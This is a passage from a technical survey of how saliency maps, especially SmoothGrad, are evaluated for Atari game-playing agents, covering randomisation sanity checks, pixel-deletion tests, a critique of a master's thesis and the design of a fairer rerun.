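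These results are compatible with the theorems on robustness. The limit that Agarwal and colleagues proved requires a bounded gradient, which neither the cubic nor the exponential has. Yeh and colleagues proved that a smoothed map is no more sensitive at x than the original maps are on average around x. For the exponential, that average is higher than the original sensitivity at x itself. A ReLU network's gradient is bounded, so a large enough σ must limit how quickly its smoothed map can change. At the small noise scales suitable for an Atari agent, an increase in σ is not guaranteed to make the map steadier.

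Tadesse and colleagues also distinguish scatter within a map from changes in the map between similar inputs. In their image example, SmoothGrad did not reduce the variation between neighbouring pixels. The measurements of expected frequency over 1,000 images are better evidence on this point, and show a reduction ranging from substantial to negligible.

They propose choosing weights for faithfulness, robustness and other properties, then computing the map that best satisfies the weighted combination. They argue that the right weights depend on the task, citing user studies in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model, while robust ones helped them predict what it would do in a changed situation. By analogy, the raw gradient suits someone looking for an agent's weakness to tiny disturbances, and a smoothed map may suit someone asking what the agent would do if the ball were elsewhere.

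### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

A different kind of test checks whether the highlighted pixels contain information that the task requires. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, ranked the pixels of every training and test image by their scores and replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. If the top-ranked pixels were important, the new classifier should be less accurate.

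The network was retrained because the original had never encountered images like the altered ones. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed largely because they were unfamiliar.

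Hooker and colleagues used three collections of photographs and averaged 15 noisy copies for each SmoothGrad map. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, a network trained on unaltered images was 66.65% accurate. The retrained networks had these accuracies:

| Ranking of pixels | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
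|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 37.2% |
| Raw gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| SmoothGrad (signed average) | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| Mean of squared gradients | 12.4% | 55.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 55.0% |

In the removal test, removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked as most important hardly reduced accuracy, so it did worse than the raw gradient and much worse than random. The mean of squares and VarGrad did far better than random. Results on the other two collections were broadly similar, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that plain SmoothGrad takes more computation than a single gradient without finding important pixels any better.

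But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of how signs are treated. Hooker and colleagues explain that squaring makes the ranking depend on a score's size but not its sign. This implies that they ranked the unsquared maps from the most positive score to the most negative. Removing the top 90% then leaves the 10% of pixels with the most negative scores, which may be among those that affect the output most. A better map would put more influential pixels at both ends of the ranking, and so would do worse in the removal test.

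The last column supports this reading. Networks trained on only SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels were 64.6% accurate, far above the 37.2% for a random 10%, so both SmoothGrad's most positive and most negative pixels seem to have been highly informative. Hooker and colleagues thought the keeping test distinguished poorly between methods, but when 10% of pixels were kept, the results ranged from about 37% to 65%.

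They also tested squaring a single raw gradient without averaging. This moved it from worse than random to slightly better than random, so the sign matters, but squaring alone does not explain the much larger gains from averaging squares. They did not publish accuracies for the absolute value of the signed average, the version of SmoothGrad recommended earlier for an agent's map, so the poor result for plain SmoothGrad doesn't settle how well that version works.

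Papers use the name "SmoothGrad Squared" for different calculations. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) squares the average gradient, whereas Hooker and colleagues average the squared gradients. Squaring the average gradient ranks pixels in the same order as taking its absolute value, so the strong results for Hooker and colleagues' version cannot be applied to the squared average.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes another problem with retraining, which is that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map traces the outline of a bird, replacing the highlighted pixels with a flat colour leaves a bird-shaped hole. This could keep accuracy high even when the map has found the right pixels.

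A network retrained without the pixels that a map marks as important may learn to use different pixels from the original network. Suppose a Breakout agent relies on the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to the top of the screen, and a map correctly identifies them. If we remove the hints and train another agent, it can learn to follow the ball instead. Its performance may hardly drop, so the correct map would get a bad score. Retraining measures which information is hard to replace, but someone debugging an agent usually wants to know which information that agent uses.

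### Why the results seem to conflict

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the mathematical definitions of such properties and found that papers often use one word for several quantities and several words for one quantity. The studies of SmoothGrad are a good example:

| Study | What the map should match | Changes to the input | Result for SmoothGrad |
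|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrpanah and colleagues | the raw gradient | vanishingly small | never better than the raw gradient, by definition |
| Tadesse and colleagues | the raw gradient | vanishingly small | less faithful, and not always more robust |
| Agarwal and colleagues | the response to noise | Gaussian, scale σ | best possible linear map |
| Yeh and colleagues | the response to erasing content | whole image or square patches | better, by 4% to 55% |
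| Hooker and colleagues | information useful to a new network | 10% to 90% of pixels replaced | worse than random when signed, much better with averaged squares |

The first four rows are compatible because smoothing moves a map away from the exact gradient but can bring it closer to the model's response to larger input changes, if the noise is not too strong. The retraining tests measure something else, and their results depend heavily on how the code treats signs.

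These experiments used image classifiers, small networks trained on tabular data, or simple mathematical functions, not game-playing agents. The mathematical results that apply to any suitable function also apply to a DQN, but the percentages do not. Removing a digit changes much of its image, whereas in Breakout the change of interest may be a four-pixel ball moving to another part of the screen.

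A SmoothGrad map can have the smallest possible average error over Gaussian noise, which alters every pixel independently, and still poorly predict the effect of a particular change in the game. To measure infidelity for a Breakout agent, I would therefore compare the raw and smoothed maps on changes that occur in the game, such as removing the ball or shifting it to another valid position.

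## Testing a map on single frames: random weights and pixel deletion

We can test a saliency map on recorded frames in two ways before changing anything in the game. The randomisation test replaces the agent's learned weights with random ones and checks that the map changes. The deletion test removes the highest-scored pixels and checks that the agent's output changes. Both tests take little compute, but a map can pass either one for the wrong reason.

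### Replacing the learned weights

The randomisation test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether popular kinds of map depend on what a network has learned. For a DQN and one frame stack, it has five steps:

1. Compute the map for the action the agent chose.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers like those the network had before training.
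3. Compute the map again for the same frame stack and action, even if the altered network prefers another action.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until all five layers are random.

The gradient map of a weighted sum is its weights, so new weights give a new map. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network's weights, so its output stays the same throughout the test, although it can look like a convincing saliency map.

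Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest score, and they computed it on both signed scores and absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and another measure compares the directions of their edges. To check these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random images, and every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

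Randomising an image classifier's weights changed the raw gradient map, but guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero almost immediately for signed values. It is therefore best to run the test on signed scores.

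SmoothGrad's map also changes a lot, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* counts this as a pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that every method that left the gradient calculation unchanged was sensitive to the weights, including one that used SmoothGrad. Rank correlations fell close to zero once the last layer was random. But the maps' max-sensitivity hardly changed, so a map can be about as steady under small input changes for a random network as for a trained one.

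Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps from these networks both differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. A game-playing agent learns from rewards and has no labels to shuffle, so replacing the weights is the more practical test.

### Why a random network can highlight the ball

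*Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that SmoothGrad's map of a randomised network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain such patterns with a network that applies one 3×3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. Over a flat area they are either all on or all off, so the derivative is constant. Near an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter's weights are.

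This could make the map of a Breakout agent with random weights look surprisingly good. If the first layer's biases are reset to zero, as they are in many programs, each unit over a black patch receives exactly zero. Standard software treats the ReLU's slope at zero as zero, so no gradient passes back through these units. The first layer's filters are 8 pixels wide, so the raw gradient map is completely black more than seven pixels from any object, and the ball, paddle and bricks stand out clearly.

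Adding noise activates about half of the background units in each copy, so a SmoothGrad map of the same network would no longer have a black background. A clean map with a bright ball is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned to follow the ball during training. Comparing the random network's map with the trained agent's makes this easy to check.

Similar maps don't always mean that a method is bad, either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a photograph of a digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network uses the digit and a random one may respond to it too, so both maps could correctly highlight the same pixels.

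To avoid this, they created images with several objects. In one task, some images contained a rectangle or a circle beside the digit. One network learned to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. Both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and the maps differed visibly from those of a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation therefore passed a version of the test that it had failed in 2018.

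Yona and Greenfeld did not test SmoothGrad, but their criticism applies to any method because it concerns the task. The hint pixels described earlier would allow a similar test on Atari. If one agent learns to follow the hints and another learns to follow the ball, a useful method should give clearly different maps for the same frame.

### Noise in a map lowers the similarity score

Low similarity counts as success in the randomisation test, which gives noisy maps an advantage. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, show this from the formula for SSIM. For patches A and B of two maps, it is

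SSIM = (2m_A·m_B + c₁)/(m_A² + m_B² + c₁) × (2C_AB + c₂)/(V_A + V_B + c₂)

where m is a patch's mean, V its variance, C_AB the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ small constants. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A map that contains no information about the network therefore gets an excellent result.

If the patches have equal means and variances, SSIM is approximately their correlation. Suppose the trained and random networks' maps share a pattern with a correlation of 0.8, and each map also contains unrelated noise with v times the pattern's variance. The measured correlation is then 0.8/(1 + v):

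| Noise variance relative to the pattern | Measured correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.08 |

The last map seems to depend strongly on the weights, although its pattern changes no more than the patterns of the others. Averaging 50 maps with independent noise would reduce the noise variance v from 9 to 0.18 and raise the correlation to 0.68. SmoothGrad can therefore do worse than the raw gradient on the random-weights test just because it removes noise.

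In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in two image classifiers. Before comparing the trained and random networks, they averaged every method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, which turns a raw gradient map into a SmoothGrad map. The SSIM rose strongly for the gradient-based maps but barely changed for guided backpropagation. The largest difference between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one classifier and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other.

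They also proposed a test that doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel:

change = (H_random − H_trained)/H_trained

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. A positive change means the scores became more evenly spread when the network's learned weights were randomized. No method was consistently best on this test, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked slightly above SmoothGrad. Like expected frequency, the histogram does not depend on where in the map the scores are.

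Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, and the entropy test scored 0.55 to 0.74. These scores are modest, and the difference between the two tests was not always statistically significant.

Randomising the upper layers first causes another problem. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output respond to it. A faithful map must leave that pixel black before and after the upper layers are randomised, so the two maps should share some structure. Very active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups of equal size feed a random layer, and the units in the first group are ten times as active. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that both groups contribute positively to a given unit in that layer and the less active group contributes more is at most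 about 3%.

Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation test and a test that covers parts of the image can rank methods in opposite orders. On three classifiers, guided backpropagation did worse than the raw gradient on the randomisation test and much better on the covering test. They recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether a map responds to the weights at all. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried passed the test when it was used this way.

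### Deleting pixels from one frame

The deletion test leaves the network unchanged and alters the frame:

1. Fix the action and compute the target output on the clean frame stack.
2. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
3. Replace the first few pixels, run the network and record the target output.
4. Continue until the whole frame is gone, and plot the output against the share of pixels replaced.
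5. Repeat with the pixels in random order and compare the areas under the two curves.

If the map is faithful, the output should fall sooner when pixels are deleted in the map's order than in the random order, giving a smaller area. An insertion test starts with a fully altered frame and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a larger area is better.

With a frame stack, we can delete a position from all four frames at once, which leaves 84 × 84 = 7,056 positions to rank. The first steps have to be small because a moving four-pixel ball covers at most 16 positions across the four frames, so a step of 84 could erase the whole ball along with 68 other positions. Replacing the first 84 positions one at a time avoids this.

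The ranking also has to account for sign, because a SmoothGrad map has positive and negative scores. If turning one pixel black lowers the output by 0.3 and turning another black raises it by 0.3, removing both leaves the output unchanged. If pixels are ranked by absolute value, these two might be removed together, producing a flat curve even though both matter. When pixels are replaced with black, it is better to rank them by the predicted fall in the output, which is the signed score times the pixel's brightness, summed over the four frames.

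### Replacement values on a black background

Replacing pixels with black removes objects from a Breakout frame without adding anything. But replacing a black pixel with black does nothing, so the test cannot show whether the agent uses an empty area, such as a gap in the wall. A map can also easily beat a random order by ranking bright pixels first. If bright objects cover 1,000 of the 7,056 positions, removing those first, in random order, erases half the ball after about 500 replacements on average, compared with about 3,500 for a fully random order.

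An edge detector could therefore pass without using any information about the agent. A fairer comparison adds a second deletion order, which removes all the bright pixels in random order before the black ones. If the map does no better than this, it marks the objects in the frame but does not show which of them the agent uses.

Grey or random values do change the background, but they also create new objects. A single light pixel on black looks like part of a ball, so the output may change because of the pixel the test added. Blurring is gentler, but it turns a small ball into a faint smear and hardly changes the inside of a large block of colour. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep their photographs closer to normal images. No replacement is neutral, so results for at least two are worth reporting.

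### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their Atari agents in the study mentioned earlier, whose journal version appeared in 2022. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. For each game, Huber and colleagues tested maps of 1,000 frame stacks from five methods:

| Method | Change to the frame | Score |
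|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | covers a square with one colour | change in the chosen action's Q-value |
| Noise Sensitivity | blurs a small circle | combined change in all Q-values |
| SARFA | blurs or blackens a small circle | change specific to the chosen action |
| RISE | darkens random parts of the frame | average Q-value when the pixel is visible |
| LIME | blackens combinations of segments | weight in a fitted linear model |

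Noise Sensitivity, which Huber and colleagues also call "noise-based", is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues mentioned earlier. Unlike SmoothGrad, it uses no random noise and no gradients.

In the randomisation test, Noise Sensitivity's map changed little when the output layer's weights were randomised. This is a serious fault, because that layer turns what the network has detected into Q-values. Huber and colleagues tried replacing the blur with black, which made almost no difference, and scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, which made the map far more dependent on the learned weights.

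The formula suggests why. Let Δh be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer, and W the output layer's weights. The Q-values change by WΔh, and Noise Sensitivity gives the pixel the score

S = ½ · ‖WΔh‖²

If the weights in W are random with mean zero and variance s², and there are A actions, the expected score is ½ · A · s² · ‖Δh‖². On average, the map therefore shows how much each blurred circle changes the hidden layer, regardless of how that change affects the output. The change in a single action's output is the sum of the hidden units' changes, each multiplied by that action's weight for the unit, so new weights can reverse its sign. A gradient map that sums squared gradients over all the actions would have the same weakness as Noise Sensitivity.

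The other methods clearly depended on the weights. LIME seemed to be an exception because its maps kept similar edges after randomisation, but Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME's segments, whose borders are the same in every map of a frame.

They chose insertion for their second test because they thought deletion was too similar to the way these five methods make their maps. They started with a frame that was fully black or filled with random values and restored 84 positions at a time. At each step they recorded the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage, which they estimated as that Q-value minus the mean Q-value of all actions.

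No method did well on all four combinations. With black replacements, Occlusion Sensitivity did very well on the Q-value and SARFA was best on the advantage. With random replacements, RISE was best on the Q-value in most games, while every method did poorly on the advantage. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, maps of random numbers beat all five methods on that last combination.

Much of this depended on whether the method and the test altered the frame in the same way. Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA had used black in these comparisons. When Huber and colleagues switched the two methods to grey squares and blurring, both did much better in the test with random replacements but fell to about the level of random maps in the test with black replacements.

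In Breakout, unlike the other games, LIME did best on most measures, though the results also varied most from frame to frame. A ranking from Ms. Pac-Man may therefore be a poor guide for a Breakout agent. Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these maps shows which region mattered most in general. Each shows only what mattered to either the state value or the choice of action, under a particular kind of change to the frame. They tested no gradient maps, so the ranking does not include SmoothGrad.

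### Running both tests at several noise scales

The tests should use only values of σ at which the agent still plays well, plus σ = 0 for the raw gradient. About 100 frame stacks from separate games are better than 100 consecutive ones, which are nearly identical.

The randomisation test requires the signed map at each σ for the trained network and for five random versions at each of the five stages. With 50 copies per map, the random versions take 100 × 5 × 5 × 50 = 125,000 backward passes per σ, slightly fewer than a three-minute video takes. A second run that starts from the bottom layer is also useful, because it removes the learned features that survive when randomisation starts from the top.

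The similarity scores need a correction for sampling error. Compute each map twice with different noise, and let r_t and r_r be the correlations between the two versions for the trained and the random network. If r is the correlation between the trained and random networks' maps, then

corrected similarity = r/√(r_t · r_r)

For example, r = 0.10 is a clear pass if r_t and r_r are both 0.90, because the corrected value is then 0.11 and the map does change with the weights. If they are both 0.15, the corrected value is 0.67, and the low similarity came mostly from sampling error. The correction does not remove the grain of the raw gradient, which is identical on every run, so higher similarity at σ = 0.02 than at σ = 0 is not evidence that smoothing made the map less faithful.

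The deletion test is easier to compare across noise scales because the agent and replacement values stay the same and only the pixel order changes. A single plot should show the curve for each σ alongside those for the random order and the shuffled bright pixels. The difference target described earlier suits explanations of the choice of action. Huber and colleagues found that insertion scores for this target varied least when left unscaled. Scaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 worked badly because some agents gave the fully altered frame a higher value than the original, so the scaling inverted those curves. Anyone who uses the results to help choose σ should check the choice on new frames.

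Passing the randomisation test shows that the map depends on the learned weights, but not that it highlights the right pixels. If a bug shifted every map 20 pixels to the right, the similarity scores would hardly change and the map would still pass. The deletion test would probably catch the bug, because it would remove the wrong pixels first.

Passing the deletion test shows that the target output is sensitive to removing the highlighted pixels from those frames. In Breakout, this can be misleading because erasing the ball from all four frames produces a screen like the one before a launch, when the agent has to press the launch button. The advantage of moving left may then collapse because the ball is missing, even if the agent never uses the ball's position to steer the paddle. A fall in the output also may not change the agent's action or score, so deletion during play is a separate test.

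## Deleting highlighted pixels while the agent plays

The deletion test can also run during play, with the game score in place of the target output. It repeats four steps at every decision:

1. Compute the map on the true frame stack, for the action the agent would choose there.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels, for example the top 1%, with black.
3. Give the altered stack to the agent and carry out the action it now chooses.
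4. Let the game move on, and return to step 1 with the new true frames.

The game stays the same, so the ball keeps bouncing even when it is missing from the agent's input. After the episode, we record the score and repeat the test with a larger share of pixels deleted. If the map highlights the pixels the agent relies on, the score should drop sharply after a small deletion.

### What a whole episode adds

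Unlike a single Q-value, the game score falls only if deleting pixels changes actions that matter. Huber and colleagues see this as a special difficulty with agents, because each decision is part of a longer policy.

Small errors also build up over an episode. Suppose deletion makes the Breakout agent miss the ball with probability p each time it comes down. The agent then makes (1 − p)/p catches per life on average, which is 99 at p = 1%, 9 at p = 10% and 1 at p = 50%. The score is therefore very sensitive to small damage, but it barely differs between two maps that both make the agent miss most balls.

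An episode is harder to interpret than a frame, though. After a few mistakes the agent reaches situations it would otherwise have avoided, so two maps are soon tested on different frames. The agent can also recover. If deleting the highlighted pixels hides the ball at one decision but not at the next, the paddle may still arrive in time.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measured this kind of recovery in a policy that controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, the arm's position readings and a written instruction. They divided each task into phases, replaced one input for a whole phase and reran the task from the start. In 38 pairs where a later input seemed to stand in for an earlier one, the later input added 6.6 percentage points more to the success rate when the earlier one was missing. They measured this on different runs from those they used to pick the pairs. A small drop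 in score therefore doesn't prove that the deleted pixels were unimportant.

### Helmboldt's test on two Breakout agents

The only published test of this kind that includes SmoothGrad seems to be a master's thesis, which was not peer-reviewed. Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two Breakout agents as double DQNs, a DQN variant that reduces overestimation of Q-values. The agents had the same network and settings, except that the training program treated each lost life as the end of the game for one of them. That agent averaged 380 points, and the other averaged 38.

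Helmboldt blacked out up to 10% of the pixels and recorded how many deletions it took to bring the score below 5% of its original level. For the better agent, this threshold is close to random play. That agent earned 100 per episode with each reward capped at 1, while a player choosing random actions earned 5 or less in 99% of 1,000 episodes. For the weaker agent, the threshold is less than two points, which a random player can beat by luck.

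| Map | Deletion needed, agent scoring 38 | Deletion needed, agent scoring 380 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Raw gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided GradCAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, two ways of segmenting the frame | 2.0%; not reached | 4.6%; 1.4% |
| GradCAM | not reached (lowest score 32%) | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | not reached (lowest score 55%) | not reached (lowest score 13%) |

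Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a score backwards through the network using fixed rules instead of computing a gradient. GradCAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the raw gradient map.

The raw gradient map needed about 100 of the 7,056 positions in a frame deleted, and LRP needed only 21 and 35. On the better agent, LRP erased the whole ball at every step. The raw map erased it only in some frames, so the ball flickered. SmoothGrad mostly selected the empty area below the bricks, which was already black, and erased the ball only occasionally. The agents often played on even with about 700 positions deleted.

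Both agents' scores collapsed when the pixels highlighted by RISE were deleted, even though this removed only a patch of bricks on the right and the ball and paddle stayed visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use those bricks as reference points. But the agents may instead play badly because the hole changes shape from one decision to the next, which never happens in Breakout. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen brick pixels would help distinguish these explanations, but the thesis has no random control.

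### One episode per setting

The agent played one episode for each map and each share of deleted pixels. The shares seem to have risen in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so each curve would have about 100 episodes. Scoring each map by its first episode below the threshold favours maps with erratic curves. If each episode has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold by bad luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will. LRP's 0.3% on the weaker agent came from such a dip, in a curve that swung between 0% and 35% of the original score.

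The GradCAM results show how noisy the weaker agent's scores were. Deleting the pixels GradCAM highlighted always removed the same few rows at the top of the frame, which Helmboldt considers irrelevant to the game, yet the agent's score still ranged from 32% to 200% of its original level. SmoothGrad's curve, from 55% to about 200%, lies within that range, so the weaker agent's scores don't distinguish deleting the pixels SmoothGrad highlighted from deleting pixels that hardly matter.

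The evidence from the better agent is stronger. With the raw gradient map, its score stayed near or below the threshold once more than 4% of the pixels were deleted. With SmoothGrad, its score declined gradually but never fell below 13% in any episode. Bad luck in single episodes would tend to cause at least one such drop, so it cannot explain their absence.

### Did the noise light up the background?

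Helmboldt suggests that the noise fills the empty part of the screen with coloured pixels and that the agent responds to them, which increases the gradients there. The map then marks pixels that are black in the real frame. Helmboldt concludes in the thesis that adding noise seems unsuited to Breakout.

The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on the noise scale. By the earlier calculation, noise creates about 160 specks at least half as bright as the ball when σ = 0.15, and almost none when σ is 0.05 or less. Helmboldt never gives a value for σ and did not vary it to see whether the highlights in the background faded. Helmboldt also writes that noisy frames should be clipped to the valid range, which would brighten the black background, but the thesis's pseudocode contains no clipping step.

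The pseudocode also differs from standard SmoothGrad by taking the absolute value of each copy's gradient before averaging, so fluctuations in the background cannot cancel. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (2024) also discarded signs when it made maps of a robot policy, averaging squared scores over five noisy copies with Captum's default settings.

The pseudocode also differentiates a different quantity. For the raw map, this is the chosen action's Q-value. For SmoothGrad, it is a loss that compares the noisy copy's Q-values with a target, in which the chosen action keeps its clean Q-value and every other action has zero. The thesis does not name this loss. If it is the squared error that trained the agents, each copy contributes the gradient of

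L = (Q(y, a) − Q(x, a))² + Σ Q(y, b)²

where x is the clean frame stack, y is the noisy copy, a is the chosen action and the sum runs over the other actions b. That gradient is

∇L = 2 · (Q(y, a) − Q(x, a)) · ∇Q(y, a) + 2 · Σ Q(y, b) · ∇Q(y, b)

The chosen action's gradient is multiplied only by the change that noise makes in its Q-value, while the other gradients are multiplied by whole Q-values. In the earlier example of an agent moving left, all four Q-values were close to 10. If noise raises each of them by 0.2, the weights are 0.4 for left and about 20.5 for each of the others, so the map mostly reflects the three actions that the agent did not take. The brick pixel was 10 times as bright as the ball pixel in the map of Q(left), and it is 31 times as bright in this one.

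This would push the ball down the ranking even without noise, though it would not by itself highlight the background. The pseudocode for GradCAM uses the same kind of loss on the clean frame, where the chosen action's term is exactly zero. GradCAM, guided GradCAM and SmoothGrad also needed more deletion than the raw gradient and LRP, which start from the output. That fits the suspicion, but the coarseness of GradCAM's maps could also explain its result. The program may also differ from the pseudocode, in which one line uses a variable that no earlier line defines.

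As in the single-frame test, replacing pixels with black cannot show whether a highlighted empty area matters. The same limitation applied to the raw gradient map, so black replacement explains why SmoothGrad's deletions had little effect but not why its map favoured the background.

The failure on the better agent is therefore probably real for the program Helmboldt ran. It could come from the noise scale, clipping, the absolute values, the loss or some combination, and Helmboldt did not vary these separately. The failure is not evidence against averaging signed gradients at a noise scale the agent can tolerate.

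### Later tests of agents and robots

Later work has improved the tests but has not settled the question about SmoothGrad. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reversed the test by showing Atari agents only the pixels that a map kept. On Enduro, the average score over five random seeds was 820 with a gradient method, 1,741 with a method that alters parts of the frame, and 2,802 with the paper's own masks. The order was the same on Seaquest and Space Invaders. But the paper's masks were trained to preserve the agent's rewards, which gives them an advantage in this test, and the comparison did not include random masks.

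*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) compared its maps of game-playing agents with those of five other methods, none of which was SmoothGrad. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) included SmoothGrad in a deletion test, but on image classifiers, where errors can't build up from one decision to the next.

The best model for a rerun comes from robotics. Kim and Park deleted inputs on 30 simulated tasks, with 16 repetitions per task, the same starting state for every method and a random ranking as a control. They measured the loss of success as the area under a curve, so higher is better:

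| How the method ranked inputs | Area | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on success when the task runs again | 0.810 | 0.746–0.861 |
| Immediate change in the robot's action | 0.670 | 0.548–0.777 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.228–0.325 |

The immediate change in the action helped identify which inputs the robot needed, but not as well as rerunning the task did. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because the best method ranked inputs with the same kind of reruns and replacements that the test used. Each input was also a whole camera view or instruction during one phase of a task, so the results are weak evidence about maps of single pixels.

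*See like a Robot* (2026) masked the robot and the target object in a robot policy's input. As controls, it moved the same mask to an irrelevant place and masked an equal number of scattered pixels. The policy succeeded 51.5% of the time with the moved mask and 52.5% with scattered pixels, but less often when the mask covered the robot and the object. The damage therefore depended on what the mask hid, not just on its size.

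### A fair rerun for SmoothGrad

A fair comparison computes every gradient map for the same agent and the same target output, such as the chosen action's Q-value minus the mean of the others. SmoothGrad should average the signed gradients. Ranking positions by the predicted fall in the output, as in the single-frame test, places black pixels after every pixel whose deletion should lower the output.

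The noise scales should start at zero and include several at which the agent still plays normally. At σ = 0, the program must reproduce the raw gradient map exactly, so a mismatch would immediately reveal a wrong target. σ = 0.1, the value Beylier and colleagues used, is also worth including even if the agent plays badly there, because it shows the effect of a common setting.

To find the cause of the 2022 result, we can compute four versions of SmoothGrad at each σ in the rerun, combining signed or absolute averaging with either the output or the loss as the target. For each version, we record how many of the top 100 positions are black in the true frame and how often deleting them removes the ball. This tests Helmboldt's explanation. If the noise alone is responsible, the signed version with the correct target should also favour the background, and more strongly as σ grows.

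Several other deletion orders are needed for comparison:

| Deletion order | What it measures |
|---|---|
| All positions at random | damage from scattered holes |
| Bright positions at random | damage from erasing objects without any knowledge of the agent |
| The map of a different frame | damage from a map's fixed preferences, such as always choosing the lower bricks |
| The ball first | damage from hiding the ball completely |

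Random deletion alone is a weak baseline. Deleting 10% of pixels at random removes all four pixels of a ball in only about one frame in 10,000, so the comparison with randomly chosen bright positions matters more. The number of deleted positions should again increase in small steps at first, for example 4, 8, 16, 35, 70 and 100.

The number of episodes needed depends on how much scores vary. If the standard deviation of a single episode's score is 40% of the agent's normal average, the difference between two maps' average scores has a standard error of 40 · √(2/N) percentage points with N episodes per map. Each map then needs 128 episodes for a 10-point difference to equal two standard errors. Every episode should begin with a few random actions, because an agent that always takes the best action in a deterministic game would otherwise repeat the same game. Using the same set of starts for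 all the maps makes the comparison fairer.

Helmboldt's two agents gave quite different curves, so a claim about Breakout agents in general needs several separately trained agents, not just more episodes from the same ones. The error bars should reflect the differences between agents. Kim and Park similarly treat each task, not each run, as one observation.

A two-minute episode with 50 copies per decision takes 90,000 backward passes, so 128 episodes take about 11.5 million for each setting. Comparing all the noise scales at a single deletion size first, and then running full curves only for the raw gradient and the most promising values of σ, takes less compute. One suitable size is 35 positions, where deleting pixels by LRP relevance stopped the better agent. The full curves should use new episodes, because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is.

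## Changing objects in the game to check what the map claims

Deleting pixels leaves holes that never occur in the game, so a drop in score may come from the holes rather than the missing objects. A more natural test is an intervention, a controlled change to an object or rule of the game. The game draws the altered scene, so the ball, paddle and bricks still look like parts of Breakout, and we can observe whether the agent behaves as we would expect from its map.

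### From a map to a prediction

A saliency map scores pixels, but people usually want to know about objects, such as whether the agent relies on the bricks. To get from one to the other, we label the pixels of each object in a set of recorded frames and add up the saliency within each object:

share of object o = (sum of |M(p)| over the pixels of o) / (sum of |M(p)| over the pixels of all objects)

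where M(p) is the map's score at pixel p. If the bricks have a share of 60% and the score display 5%, we would expect a change to the bricks to hurt the agent much more than a change to the score display. The test then has five steps:

1. Write down the change, the behaviour it should cause and the result that would count against the map.
2. Change the object in the game's program and leave the rules alone.
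3. As a control, make a change of similar size to an object with a low share.
4. Play many episodes with and without each change, using several separately trained agents.
5. Compare the scores, or a more specific behaviour such as which of two balls the agent hits.

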